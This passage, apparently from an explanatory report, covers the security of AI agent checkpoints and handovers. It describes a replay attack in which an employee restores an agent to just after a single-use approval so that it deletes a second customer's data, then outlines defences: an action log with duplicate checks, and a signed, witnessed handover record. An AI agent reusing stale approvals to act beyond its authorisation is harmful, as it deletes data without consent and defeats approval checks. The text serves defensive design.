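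In the second attack, an employee gets a manager's single-use approval to delete one customer's data. After the deletion, he restores the agent to its state just after the approval and has it delete another customer's data. This worked in both attempts against a server that checked only the approval's signature, but a server that kept a list of used approvals rejected every attempt.

The samples are small and the services were simulated, but Zheng and colleagues found reports of repeated or stale tool actions in all 12 frameworks they surveyed, and none guaranteed that an action would happen exactly once. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) has since formally specified correct resumption, measured how well five frameworks comply with the specification and supplied a repair.

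The proposed defence, ACRFence, keeps a log of irreversible actions outside the agent. After a restore, a small language model compares each new request with the log. If only details such as the reference number differ, ACRFence returns the recorded reply without acting again. If the recipient or the amount has changed, it blocks the request until somebody explicitly starts a new branch. Zheng and colleagues have not yet built or tested ACRFence, and they acknowledge that an attacker might fool the language model. The pump maker could protect payments more simply by having its harness assign the reference number and save it in the checkpoint. The second request would then carry the same number as the first, and the bank could reject it as a duplicate.

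### What a handover record must contain

In *Beyond Memory*, He and Yu (2026) define an agent's continuity as an unbroken, authorised line of accepted states. Their design, the Continuity Kernel, checks each change against the rules in force before it, so a change cannot authorise itself. If the rules require the head of IT to approve a new model, a technician can't bypass them with a change that installs the model and also gives technicians the right to approve it.

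In a handover, the system withdraws the old copy's authority before activating the new copy. In between, neither copy may act for the agent, which is inconvenient but prevents a crash from leaving two active copies. Restoring old data also counts as a new step in the agent's history. The agent recovers its January notes but keeps today's permissions, so an approval withdrawn in February stays withdrawn. In a computer check of 2.8 million states of a simplified model, He and Yu found no violations of these rules. The check does not cover faults in real databases or networks.

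Their *Cognitive Continuity Test* specifies most of what a record of such a step should contain. For the purchasing agent's move to a new model, it might look like this:

| Entry | In the example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and step number | Purchasing agent, step 41 | Ties the record to one agent and one step |
| Hashes of the old and new states | Two 64-character strings | Fix what the successor takes over |
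| List of changes | New model and host, memory unchanged | Lets a verifier apply the changes and recompute the second hash |
| Approval | Signature of the head of IT, with role and powers | Shows who appointed the successor |
| Rules in force | Hash of the policy before the change | Stops later rules from altering the verdict |
| Evidence | Signed result of a test of the spending limit | Supports any claim that the rules require |
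| Storage receipt | Signature of the storage service over both hashes | Shows that the service saved the proposed successor |
| Activation | Epoch 8 begins, epoch 7 ends | Shows that the successor took over and the old copy lost its authority |

The last entry comes from the Continuity Kernel. The storage service also issues receipts for proposals that are later rejected, so without that entry a verifier could mistake a proposal for a completed handover.

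He and Yu's checker gives one of three verdicts. A record is "valid" if every check succeeds, "invalid" if something in it contradicts the rules, and "indeterminate" if evidence is merely missing. The pump maker can supply missing evidence later. The bearing supplier should not ship on an indeterminate record, but it has no reason to accuse anyone of fraud.

The date on an approval needs outside confirmation. A thief who steals the head of IT's key in June could sign an approval and backdate it to May, before the company cancelled the key. An independent witness can rule this out if it received the record's hash in May.

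Even a complete and valid record only describes a past event. Anyone, including the contractor, can copy it, and it remains valid after the agent moves on to step 42. The pump maker should therefore add the successor's public key to the approved record. The supplier can then send a nonce, check the signed answer against that key, and ask the witness whether step 41 is still the latest.
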